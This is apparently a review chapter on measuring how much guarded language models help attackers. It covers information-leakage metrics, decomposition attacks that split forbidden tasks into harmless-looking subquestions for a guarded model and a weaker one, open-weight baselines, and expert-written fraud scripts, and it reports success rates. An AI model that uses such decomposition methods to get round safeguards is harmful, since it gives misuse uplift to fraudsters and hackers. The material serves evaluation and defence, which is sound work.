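Accuracy records only which option the attacker picks. An attacker who was 40% sure of the right answer, and preferred it to the others, gets the same mark after becoming 90% sure. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the change in confidence itself. They call their quantity impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \cdot \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

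The two probabilities are the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after questioning the guarded model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

As a harmless example, a teacher is taking a class to one of four towns and refuses to say which. A pupil with no idea gives each town a 25% chance. The pupil then asks how long the drive is, whether to bring boots and whether there is a beach. The teacher answers all three questions, and the pupil now gives the right town a 70% chance. The ratio of the two beliefs is 2.8, its natural logarithm is about 1.03, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives a leakage of about 0.72 nats. If the pupil had become certain of the right town, the leakage would have been 1.39 nats, the most anyone starting from 25% can gain.

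The logarithm alone is a standard measure of how much evidence has shifted someone's view. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief because the logarithm gives the same score to an attacker whose belief rises from 10% to 90% and one whose belief rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, as both rises are ninefold. The first attacker now practically knows the answer, while the second still thinks it very unlikely. With the weighting, their scores are 1.98 and 0.02 nats.

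The weighting also makes random variation in the attacker's confidence look like leakage, even when the answers contain no useful information. Suppose the pupil's belief in the right answer rises from 25% to 70% on one question and falls from 70% to 25% on another. On average the pupil knows no more than before, but the scores are +0.72 and −0.26, so the mean leakage is +0.23 nats. An evaluator would want a control with irrelevant answers to measure this effect.

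To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues used two small attacking models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, against the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A separate filter checked the large model's inputs and outputs. The researchers used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, all of which the filter would block if asked directly. For each question, they measured the attacking model's belief by the probabilities it gave to the four options. The attacking model then asked two rounds of three subquestions, and the researchers measured the probabilities again. They repeated this five times per question and left out questions on which the attacking model was already nearly certain.

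They compared decomposition with PAIR, in which the attacking model keeps rewording a single request to get a full answer. The results below are mean leakage in nats, with standard errors. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods worked equally well.

| Attacking model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
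| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

For an attacker who began at 25%, a leakage of 0.95 nats would mean ending at about 81%, and 0.43 nats would mean ending at about 55%. Decomposition had the higher mean in all four comparisons, and the difference is statistically convincing in all but Mistral-7B on chemistry, where it could easily be chance. Mistral-7B's larger numbers don't show that it finished at a higher percentage than Llama-3.1-8B, because an attacker who starts higher has less to gain. An attacker who moves from 60% to 90% scores only 0.36 nats but finishes well ahead of one who moves from 25% to 55% and scores 0.43.

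Brown and colleagues object to using WMDP for this purpose, because an attacker rarely needs decomposition to get its questions answered. The objection has less force against the 99 questions used here, because Glukhov and colleagues chose ones that their filter would block. But they had added that filter themselves, and the large model is free to download, so a real attacker with enough computing power could have run it without the filter and skipped the decomposition. The experiment is good evidence that harmless-looking answers can add up to a forbidden one, but much weaker evidence of how far Llama-3.1-70B improves on what an attacker could already get.

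### Forbidden answers and forbidden knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues use the measure to separate two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, such as a banned set of instructions. The attack either succeeds or fails, and the developer can in principle check each answer against a list of forbidden ones. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, whether or not the model ever states it. This attacker's success is a matter of degree, because each answer may shift their belief a little.

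The teacher kept the secret completely by the first standard, since the name of the town never came up, but leaked 0.72 nats by the second. Most tests of refusal apply the first standard, judging whether each answer is acceptable on its own. That works when the output is itself the harm, as with an abusive message. The second standard is a better fit for a project with many steps, where each output is only material for the next step.

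Only belief in the forbidden answers counts as leakage. If the teacher's replies had convinced the pupil of the wrong town, the pupil would have become more certain, but Glukhov and colleagues would not count that against the teacher. An evaluator therefore needs to know the right answer in advance, which is easy with four options. For a design, a plan or a piece of software, many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and nobody can list them all or measure the attacker's belief in each. The general definition covers such cases by adding up the leakage over every forbidden answer, but Glukhov and colleagues didn't try this in their experiments.

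Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot cap leakage without limiting what honest users learn. One scheme they analyse returns the model's real answer with a fixed probability and a blank otherwise. Suppose the most revealing single answer would leak 0.5 nats, and the developer wants to allow at most 0.1 nats over twelve questions. In the simplest case, where the leaks add up, each question may leak only about 0.008 nats, so the model can give a real answer less than 2% of the time, to honest users as well as attackers. The developer also cannot set the cap without an attacker profile, because working out which answer is most revealing requires assuming what attackers already believe.

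### Why the baseline moves

The BSD experiments take their baseline from an attacker who uses Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models available. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger downloadable models in its place, using six subquestions each time.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 81% | 47 points |
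| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 points | 83% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 88% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | 12 points |

Qwen2.5-72B scores 68% on its own, while the smaller Qwen model scored 45.3% with GPT-5's help. An attacker would have gained more by downloading the larger model than by using the smaller one to query GPT-5. With the two Qwen models as baselines, GPT-5's uplift is between zero and ten points.

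The larger uplifts in the table are partly an artefact of refusals. Kimi K2 and Llama-3.1-405B refused some of the questions, which lowered the scores they got on their own and means they don't meet the definition of an unrestricted model. An attacker with a version that didn't refuse would start from a higher baseline and gain less. The zero uplift for Qwen3-235B may be too low, because the answer key was based on agreement among models that included a Qwen3 model, which probably inflates Qwen3-235B's own score. The researchers also spent less effort on tuning these runs and expect that more tuning could improve the decomposed scores.

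Evaluators face the same problem every time someone releases a stronger open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Brown and colleagues could cite a lag of at least six months between the best open-weight and the best proprietary models when they designed their test. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag isn't shrinking steadily.

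On the same index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier, scores 150.0. The margins of error are much wider than that difference, so the two are roughly level. If evaluators repeated the BSD experiment with an unrestricted version of Kimi K2.6 as the baseline, they would have little reason to expect much uplift from GPT-5, even though GPT-5 would not have changed.

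A general index can mislead about a particular kind of harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated intrusions. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models AISI had tested earlier. The lag was longer on the simulated intrusions, which are closer to what a real attacker has to do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

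These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch AI's index, a lag of four months would really be closer to eight. According to the same analysis, however, some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and make the gap look too wide.

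Even an attacker who owns an equally capable model can gain from a developer's service. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose computer produces one token (a word or word fragment) per second, while the developer's hardware produces a hundred. A page-long answer of 600 tokens would take ten minutes on the attacker's computer and six seconds on the developer's hardware, so the service lets the attacker try more ideas in the same number of weeks. The developer may also have connected its model to search tools or private data that the attacker lacks. A baseline should therefore specify the hardware and software around the weak model as well as its name.

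A rising baseline lowers uplift without making anyone safer. Suppose a model with safeguards raises an attacker's success rate from 10% to 50%, and a year later a new open-weight model raises the baseline to 45%. The first model's uplift has fallen from 40 points to 5, but only because the attacker is now far more dangerous without it. A developer who looked only at uplift could conclude that the model no longer needed safeguards. If several developers reasoned this way in turn, each could release a model that added five points to the last, and none would cross a ten-point uplift threshold. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by publishing both success rates, the difference between them, the date of the baseline, and the model used to set it.

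Replacing the baseline figure isn't enough to update an old result, because in these experiments the attacker's own model also writes the subquestions and combines the answers. A better attacker model therefore raises both the baseline and the success rate with the guarded model's help. With GPT-5 as the guarded model, the attacker's success rate rose from 45% to 78% when Qwen2.5-72B replaced Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker's model. Subtracting the new baseline of 68% from the old success rate of 45% would give an uplift of −23 points, but repeating the experiment gave +10.

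## Splitting a harmful task into steps

When Brown and colleagues measured uplift, the attacker's own model wrote the subquestions and combined the answers, so its skill at both affected the result. Evaluators who simulate this kind of attacker need to choose who splits the task, how finely to split it, whether later requests depend on earlier answers, and who combines the answers.

### The four settings in a balloon launch

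Suppose a school class wants to send a camera to a height of 30 kilometres on a weather balloon. The pupils have to weigh the payload, work out how much helium to buy, choose a parachute, predict from the wind where everything will land, pick a date, notify the aviation authority and collect the camera. They can ask a language model about any of these steps.

The list of steps could come from the evaluator, an outside expert, a weak model or a strong one. A meteorologist would include the landing forecast, but a pupil might ask only about the camera, the balloon and the helium, get three correct answers, and still lose the camera because it lands in a lake. As in the six-step task, evaluators who supply the right list have given the simulated attacker much of the plan.

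The pupils could ask three broad questions or a dozen narrow ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) defines how finely a task is split by the number of steps in each subtask, so a twelve-step task could be split into three subtasks of four steps or twelve of one. Narrow questions are usually easier to answer, but each additional question is another chance to fail. If the model gets each of three broad questions right 85% of the time, independently, the whole plan is right 61% of the time. With twelve narrow questions, the plan is right 54% of the time if each answer is 95% reliable, and 89% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Splitting may not help on short tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that removing only the splitting from an AI system for operating phones lowered its score by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but that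 splitting brought no significant gain on short tasks confined to a single screen.

The amount of helium depends on the payload's weight, and the landing forecast depends on how fast the balloon rises. The pupils can wait for each answer and use it in the next question, or write all the questions in advance and guess the weight. If they guess one kilogram and the payload weighs one and a half, the later answers will be wrong for their balloon even if the model made no mistake. But if they ask in sequence, an early error carries forward into later answers. In tests with a Claude model, *OrchestraBench* (2026) found that a measure of how far an error in meaning spreads rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as chains grew from three steps to seven.

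Whether steps depend on each other is partly a result of how someone splits the task. If the pupils ask about weight and helium in one question, the dependence between the two falls within a single step. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) split ten organisational tasks in a second, equally reasonable way, and for three of them this changed the verdict on whether the parts needed coordination.

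Someone also has to combine the answers into one plan and notice that the forecast puts the camera in a lake on the chosen date. A careful adult would probably catch this, but a weak model might just paste the answers together. If the evaluators combine the answers themselves, the simulated attacker benefits from their judgement.

### An attacker who picks a model and a prompt

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) defined an attacker who can split tasks in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The attacker has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and a goal, written as a test $r$ that equals 1 for an output the attacker wants and 0 for any other. On turn $n$, the attacker takes the record $\tau$ of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, and chooses the next prompt and the next model:

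$$a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n)$$

The chosen model returns an output, $o_n = m_n(x_n)$. If $r(o_n) = 1$, the attacker wins. If not, the attacker takes another turn, and after $N$ unsuccessful turns the attacker fails.

This definition is general enough to cover an ordinary misuse test, where the set contains only one model, and people who change their plan halfway through, since the attacker sees the whole record. It also generously assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, because the test $r$ is one of the attacker's inputs. The pupils, however, can't check the landing forecast until they have launched the balloon.

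The attackers in the experiments are much simpler. In the manual attack, the researchers devise one split and use it for every case. A guarded model does the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model then makes the simple change that the guarded model would refuse to make. In the automated attack, the weaker model reads the harmful task and proposes three related harmless ones. The guarded model solves these, and the weaker model is given the three solutions and attempts the original task.

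The manual attacker therefore takes two turns and the automated one takes five. Neither checks the result and tries again, so the experiments use little of the freedom the definition allows. The automated attacker also splits the task only in a loose sense, because the three related tasks are more like worked examples than pieces of the original. It is as if the pupils asked how to plan a kite display, a drone flight and a model-rocket recovery, then planned the balloon launch by analogy.

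### What the combinations achieved

Jones and colleagues tried four kinds of task. They split two by hand: writing programs with a deliberate security flaw and making explicit images. They split the other two automatically: writing hacking scripts and writing tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. They ran the experiments in April and May 2024, with models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the comparisons between scores now matter more than the scores themselves.

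The flawed programs came from 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. The attacker succeeded if the program performed its intended task and contained the flaw. The hacking scripts came from 130 tasks, and each of the three image sets had 100 captions. The guarded model was OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, for the text and code rows below.

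The researchers added a control, which they call single-model decomposition, to find out whether a gain came from splitting the task or from using a second model. In this control, the weaker model carries out every step, including those the guarded model would otherwise do.

| Task | Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, with the split | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
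| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed programs | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion | 0% | 12% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Tweets aimed at one user | Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
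| Tweets aimed at two users | Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

Llama 2 70B, a large downloadable model from Meta, scored 42.7% when combined with Claude 3 Opus and at most 3.3% without it. Opus alone refused every request and scored zero. Llama alone scored 2.0% when given the task as a single request, but it refused 46% of those requests, which may partly explain the low score. In a control where Llama carried out both steps of the split itself, it refused only 3% of the time and still scored 3.3%, so its low score there was mainly due to a lack of ability rather than refusals.

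The jump from 3.3% to 42.7% still overstates how much Opus helped an attacker. Anyone who could download Llama 2 70B could also download Mistral 7B, which is a tenth of the size and succeeded 24.3% of the time alone. The best weaker model reached 25.3% unaided and the best pair reached 49.7%, a gain of about 24 points instead of 39. Splitting the task did not produce that gain, since Mistral 7B did seven points worse when it followed the split by itself. It would have had to write a sound program and then alter it without breaking it, so it could fail at either step.

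For the tweets, by contrast, most of the single-user gain came from splitting the task. In the control, splitting raised Mistral 7B's success from 47.3% to 68.0% with no help from any other model. Adding Opus raised it another 3.7 points, about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Without the control, evaluators would have credited Opus with all 24 points. When tweets had to work on two users at once, Opus added 8.4 points. Jones and colleagues suggest that combining models helps more as tasks get harder, but two levels of difficulty are too few to establish a trend.

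They also conclude that the danger will grow as either model in the pair improves. Their evidence about the guarded model is thin, because Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and its score with Opus differed by no more than the margin of error. The choice of weaker model affected the results a great deal, but ability was only part of the reason. Llama 2 13B scored 4.0% with Opus, less than the smaller Llama 2 7B, because it refused to make the final change 84% of the time.

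### A model as grader and a model as author of the tasks

GPT-4 graded everything except the images, which the researchers labelled by hand without knowing how each had been made. For the flawed programs, GPT-4 read the code and answered yes or no to whether it would run properly and whether it contained the flaw. The roughly 12,000 outputs were too many for paid experts to grade, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help.

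Jones and colleagues argue that a grader's mistakes should affect single models and combinations equally. Such mistakes would shrink the measured gap between them without reversing it. If a grader passes 10% of bad programs and fails 20% of good ones, a rise in the true success rate from 0% to 50% would appear as a rise from 10% to 45%.

It would be a bigger problem if the grader, GPT-4, favoured well-presented code. In the combined condition, the final program is an edited version of one that Opus wrote, so it may look more professional whether or not it works. The researchers reply that the same weaker model writes the final output in both conditions, but this is less reassuring when that model starts from Opus's polished draft. GPT-4 did reject nearly all the complete programs that Llama 2 70B wrote alone, so it was not passing everything.

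Later work gives some reason to doubt graders' accuracy. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted realistic mistakes in chemistry answers. A grader that looked for expected technical terms lowered its score for only 10.5% of the mistakes, while one that compared each part of the answer with a reference answer caught 50.9%. When human experts chose the better of two answers, the first grader made the same choice 75% of the time, but picking the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time. These results show that a grader can agree with experts fairly often and still miss most of the errors that would ruin an attacker's work. The figures don't transfer directly to GPT-4's yes-or-no judgements on code, which are a different method in a different field.

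The tasks were also synthetic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming exercises and the flaws, and was then tested as a guarded model, so the exercises may have suited it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions vary slightly less than human-written ones would. They also calculated their margins of error as if the 300 cases were independent, although the cases come from only 100 exercises. If the three cases from each exercise always succeeded or failed together, the standard error on the 42.7% would be about five points instead of three, which is still very small compared with the gap.

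### Later tests of the same design

Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks from the 2024 study, so an attacker using those models would not need to split the tasks. They also object that the study did not compare splitting with other established ways around refusals, so it could not show that splitting was the attacker's best option. Jones and colleagues accept that other methods might have scored higher on some of their tasks.

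BSD keeps the automated design but replaces the tasks with questions that newer models do refuse, so it is not an exact replication. The main pattern held, with a weak model and GPT-5 together outperforming either alone, though by a smaller margin than Llama 2 70B and Opus had.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) extended the idea to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks derived from 101 templates written by hand. Each template is a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Each task must be harmful as a whole but harmless at each step, and too hard for a weak unrestricted agent. GPT-4o then splits each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

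Kothamasu and colleagues found that leading agents refused most harmful tasks when given them whole but refused far fewer of the subtasks, and often completed the harmful task without any sign of recognising it. Three safety filters, given the subtasks one at a time, labelled about 97% of them harmless. If the flags were independent, about a sixth of six-part tasks would still contain at least one flagged subtask.

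DecompBench contains only tasks designed to split into harmless pieces. It is good evidence that checking requests one at a time fails on such tasks, but it cannot show what share of real harmful projects can be split this way. Some projects may have an essential step that looks harmful no matter how the work is divided.

The tests differ on all four settings:

| Test | Who makes the split | How fine | Do later requests depend on earlier answers? | Who combines the results |
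|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, manual | The researchers, once for all cases | 2 steps | Yes, the second step edits the first output | The weaker model |
| Jones and colleagues, automated | The weaker model | 3 related tasks | Only the final attempt does | The weaker model |
| Brown and colleagues, BSD | The weaker model | Up to 12 subquestions | Only the final choice does | The weaker model |
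| Kothamasu and colleagues, DecompBench | GPT-4o | 3 to 9 subtasks | GPT-4o fixes the list first, but later subtasks can use earlier results | Nobody separately, since the agent's actions add up |

None of these attackers uses an answer to decide what to ask next, which is probably the most ordinary way to use a chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues' attacking model came slightly closer, with two rounds of questions.

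### Why the attacker has to be limited

Jones and colleagues note that combining models gains an attacker nothing if the attacker could do the task unaided. Such a person could write the flawed program and have any model copy it out, and the test would count the copy as misuse. The attacker therefore has to be "bounded", meaning unable to produce the output alone. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025) similarly assumes that people who try to fool an automated marker don't have the right answer, since otherwise they could hand it in.

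They consider this realistic in two situations. One is automation, where a person writes a single strategy in advance and has models apply it to many cases. The other is a future in which models produce things that no human could. Their experiments mostly concern automation, although they think some of the outputs would be hard for most people to write.

Automation limits how much work the attacker does, but not necessarily how much they know. The exercises are at the level of an advanced programming class, so a good programmer could write all 300 flawed programs given enough time. The models would save that person weeks of work, but a success rate doesn't measure time saved. Suppose the programmer needs three hours per program, and the two models produce a draft in two minutes that works 43% of the time. The time saved then depends on how long the programmer takes to check each draft. If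 checking takes ten minutes, each working program takes about 28 minutes instead of three hours.

These two situations also leave out the kind of attacker many safety policies describe, a person who can't do something specialists do routinely. Brown and colleagues simulate that limit directly by using a weak model that can't answer the questions alone.

Using a weak model to simulate an attacker has a limitation, because the model is weak at everything while a person's abilities are uneven. An events manager who has never seen a weather balloon may know nothing about helium but still be very good at dividing up a project, spotting a missing step and noticing that two answers conflict.

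Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the ability to split a task into subquestions can be separated from the ability to answer them. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B on 700 examples of harmless exam questions split by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. With the retrained splitter and more subquestions per task, the attacker's success rate rose from 45.3% to 50.6% when the guarded model was GPT-5, and from 52.0% to 68.8% when it was OpenAI's o3. The larger number of subquestions may account for some of this gain. But when the original Qwen2.5-7B answered the subquestions instead of the guarded model, the retrained splitter made little difference, adding two points with six subquestions and losing about one with nine, so the retraining had evidently improved the questions without teaching the model the answers.

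### When the split contains someone else's knowledge

Evaluators can easily make a simulated attacker too knowledgeable by accident. *MedFuzz* (2024) is a harmless example in which the extra knowledge is deliberate. One copy of GPT-4 rewrites medical exam questions to mislead another copy. The researchers give only the first copy the correct answer, because its rewrites must not change that answer. The copies have the same abilities and differ only in what the researchers put in their prompts.

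In misuse tests, the task description can give the attacker similar information. The attackers in the flawed-program experiment received the name and an explanation of a suitable flaw, both written by Claude 3 Opus. A novice would have to think of a flaw first, which may be the hardest part. In BSD, the weak model sees the four answer options before it writes its subquestions, and in one published example it asks about the options one after another.

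In DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues tried to avoid giving the simulated attacker unrealistic advantages. They gave GPT-4o the harmful task and a description of the computer system, but not the hand-written graph from which the task came. This is a sensible precaution, but an outsider may not have a description of the system, and GPT-4o is still a better planner than the weak agents that the benchmark uses to define a hard task.

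Testers still have good reason to give the simulated attacker a strong split of the task. Some real attackers are specialists, and a developer who wants to rule out serious harm has to consider them. People also ask for help in pieces without being told to. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes attackers who use chat assistants for small technical jobs, such as answering a question about a system or finding an error in code. These attackers split the task themselves, often drawing on years of experience.

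Weak models can be bad at splitting a harmful task into steps. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subquestions from BSD's attacker, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The attacker wrote its list of subquestions in advance, so it couldn't revise them after a refusal as a person would. A low score from such an attacker may reflect poor planning more than effective safeguards.

Studies of harmless tasks give some idea of how much it matters which model splits the task. In *StructRL* (2026), robots succeeded 49.1% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 split their tasks and 45.7% when a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did. But both models worked from the researchers' written requirements for a good split, which probably narrowed the gap. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models on splitting work, delegating it and combining the results, and found a small Qwen model noticeably weaker than the larger ones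 at delegating and combining. The gap could be wider for harmful tasks, because the pieces must be acceptable to the guarded model as well as useful.

When an expert splits a harmful task into steps, the test can end up measuring the expert's plan instead of the model. Many safety policies are concerned with a novice working alone, who has nobody to write the steps. If the novice in a test succeeds only because an expert wrote them, the developer may restrict a model that would have been little help to a real novice. Having a weak model split the task is also cheap and easy to repeat, and the result doesn't depend on which expert was available.

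Evaluators don't have to settle this by argument, because they can measure what the split contributes. They run the test with each split, and with each of two models answering the subquestions. For the balloon launch, the success rates might look like this:

| | Weak model answers | Model under test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' own split | 20% | 45% |
| Meteorologist's split | 35% | 70% |

The meteorologist's list adds 15 points even with the weak model. The model under test adds 25 points for pupils who make their own list and 35 for pupils who have the meteorologist's. An evaluator who compared only the 70% with the 20% would report an uplift of 50 points and credit the model with the meteorologist's work. Single-model decomposition and Brown and colleagues' check on the retrained splitter are partial versions of this design.

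The right row depends on the attacker profile. A class with no adviser belongs in the first row, and a group that includes someone who has launched balloons before belongs in the second. If the evaluators think the pupils could get the meteorologist's list from the model under test, the simulated pupils should have to ask the model for it. In a misuse test, the model might refuse that request, and the evaluators would miss the refusal if they supplied the list themselves.

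## Fixed scripts of steps written with experts

Evaluators who give the simulated attacker a list of steps can also write every request in advance, producing a fixed script that stays the same whatever the model answers. For the balloon launch, a meteorologist would write the questions about helium, wind and landing before the test, and the simulated pupils would ask every model those exact questions. Evaluators usually write scripts for crimes with the help of police officers or security specialists, because few AI researchers have experience investigating crimes such as fraud.

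### From case records to requests

The evaluators begin with records of past crimes, such as incident databases and police reports. They list what the offenders did in each case, in order, then group actions with the same purpose into stages. Criminologists call the resulting sequence a crime script. For each stage, the evaluators ask what an offender would need to know or produce and turn that into a request to the model.

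Suppose researchers had reports of thirty school balloon launches. Some classes bought helium from a party shop and others from a gas supplier, but every class had to get it, so "obtaining gas" becomes a stage of the script. That stage could include a request for the amount of helium the balloon needs, followed by a request for more detail. Launches that nobody wrote up would be missing from the reports, just as frauds that nobody noticed are missing from crime records.

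Specialists have already done much of this sorting for cyberattacks. In 2011, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin published the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the compromised machine) and actions on objectives. Defenders like it because they can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. For the same reason, a model that helps with six stages may be of little use to an attacker who can't manage the remaining one.

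ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, not a sequence of steps. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as obtaining passwords or staying on a machine after a restart. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the ways analysts have seen attackers pursue that aim. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of the technology company Cisco call ATT&CK the industry standard and count 44 techniques under reconnaissance and 457 under defence evasion. An evaluator can use the kill chain to put requests in order and ATT&CK to check which kinds of behaviour the script leaves out.

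### The UK fraud study

Neither framework fits fraud very well, since a romance scam may involve no intrusion at all. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, therefore drew up their own stages. The researchers, who work at AISI, used incident records, research on crime scripts and the UK's Fraud Act 2006. The Act defines fraud by what offenders do and intend, whatever their methods, so the stages should remain valid as methods change. There are six:

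1. planning and preparation
2. gathering intelligence about targets
3. falsification, such as impersonating a person or forging documents
4. engagement and execution, from first contact to obtaining money or data
5. evading detection
6. scaling up to reach more victims

An appendix maps these stages to a list of malicious uses of language models based on ATT&CK. Falsification and engagement both map to social engineering (manipulating people), so another team could reasonably have merged the two stages.

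The study's three scenarios are romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which the offender poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money. The researchers wrote each scenario for three types of actor: a person with few technical skills, a person who knows programming or security, and an organised group. Each of the nine combinations has six stages, and each stage has an opening question and a follow-up that asks for more detail. The researchers wrote each set of twelve requests twice, once stating a criminal purpose and once giving an educational, creative or research purpose, for a total of 216 requests.

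Police and policy experts took part in workshops throughout. They reviewed the stages, scenarios and actor profiles, suggested changes to the requests, and scored sample answers.

The researchers then ran the scripts on fourteen models from five developers. Two were unrestricted models, retrained to remove their safeguards. Some runs included standing instructions intended to weaken a model's safeguards. The combinations produced 1,674 conversations of twelve requests each, or 20,088 evaluations, and the researchers ran each one five times.

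An autograder, GPT-4.1, read each answer along with the earlier conversation and scored it from 1 to 6 on two scales.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic web search gives |
| 3 | Tailored draft that needs more work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Material ready for immediate use | Detailed guidance, including troubleshooting |
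| 5 | Tool that works under human oversight | New or hard-to-find details |
| 6 | Tool that needs minimal human direction | Predictions of future developments |

The autograder agreed with human experts somewhat less than the experts agreed with each other on actionability (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), and about as much on information access (0.79 against 0.76). Mai and colleagues list weaker agreement on information access as a limitation, but their figures show weaker agreement on actionability.

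### How much help the models gave

Scores were two or below for 88.5% of answers on actionability and 67.5% on information access. Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give criminals relatively little help unless the criminals put great effort into bypassing safeguards.

That conclusion fits the scores for actionability better than those for information access. On actionability, only 5.6% of answers scored four or above and 5.9% scored three. On information access, 7.5% scored four or above and 25% scored three, so by the study's own scale, almost a third of the answers were better than what a person would get from basic searching.

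The percentages also depend on which requests and models were tested. Half of the requests stated a criminal purpose. Seventeen of the thirty model settings the study lists are versions of Claude with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted scores when the stated purpose was innocent. A fraudster who gives an innocent reason and picks the most helpful model would do much better than average.

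Mai and colleagues give a 94% interval of 88.3% to 88.7% for the 88.5% figure. The interval is narrow because five runs of each evaluation produced about 100,000 answers. But the choice of the 216 requests probably adds much more uncertainty, and repeated runs don't reduce it, as with the fifty BSD questions.

The two unrestricted models gave far more usable material. On actionability, 22.5% of their answers scored four or above, compared with about 4.4% for the guarded models, assuming each model setting contributed equally to the total. On information access, the unrestricted models reached only 10.7%, not far above the overall 7.5%. The highest predicted score for actionability, 3.26, came from an unrestricted version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. The guarded Mistral Medium scored higher than it on information access, 3.11 to 2.85. For this kind of crime, whether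 a model will write the material seems to matter more than the extent of its knowledge.

Anyone can download the small Llama model, so a fraudster who already has it would gain little ready-made material from a guarded model that scores lower. The study did not test attackers using both models, so it measures how much each answer helps, not how much a guarded model adds to what a free one already provides.

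### An effect of stated intent

To separate the influence of each factor, Mai and colleagues fitted an ordered logistic regression, a statistical model for scores that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each factor, they report the gap between its most and least helpful options.

| Factor | Options | Span, actionability | Span, information access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | 4.82 | 2.98 |
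| Framing (stated purpose) | 2 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Type of fraud | 3 | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Actor type | 3 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Instructions meant to weaken safeguards | 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

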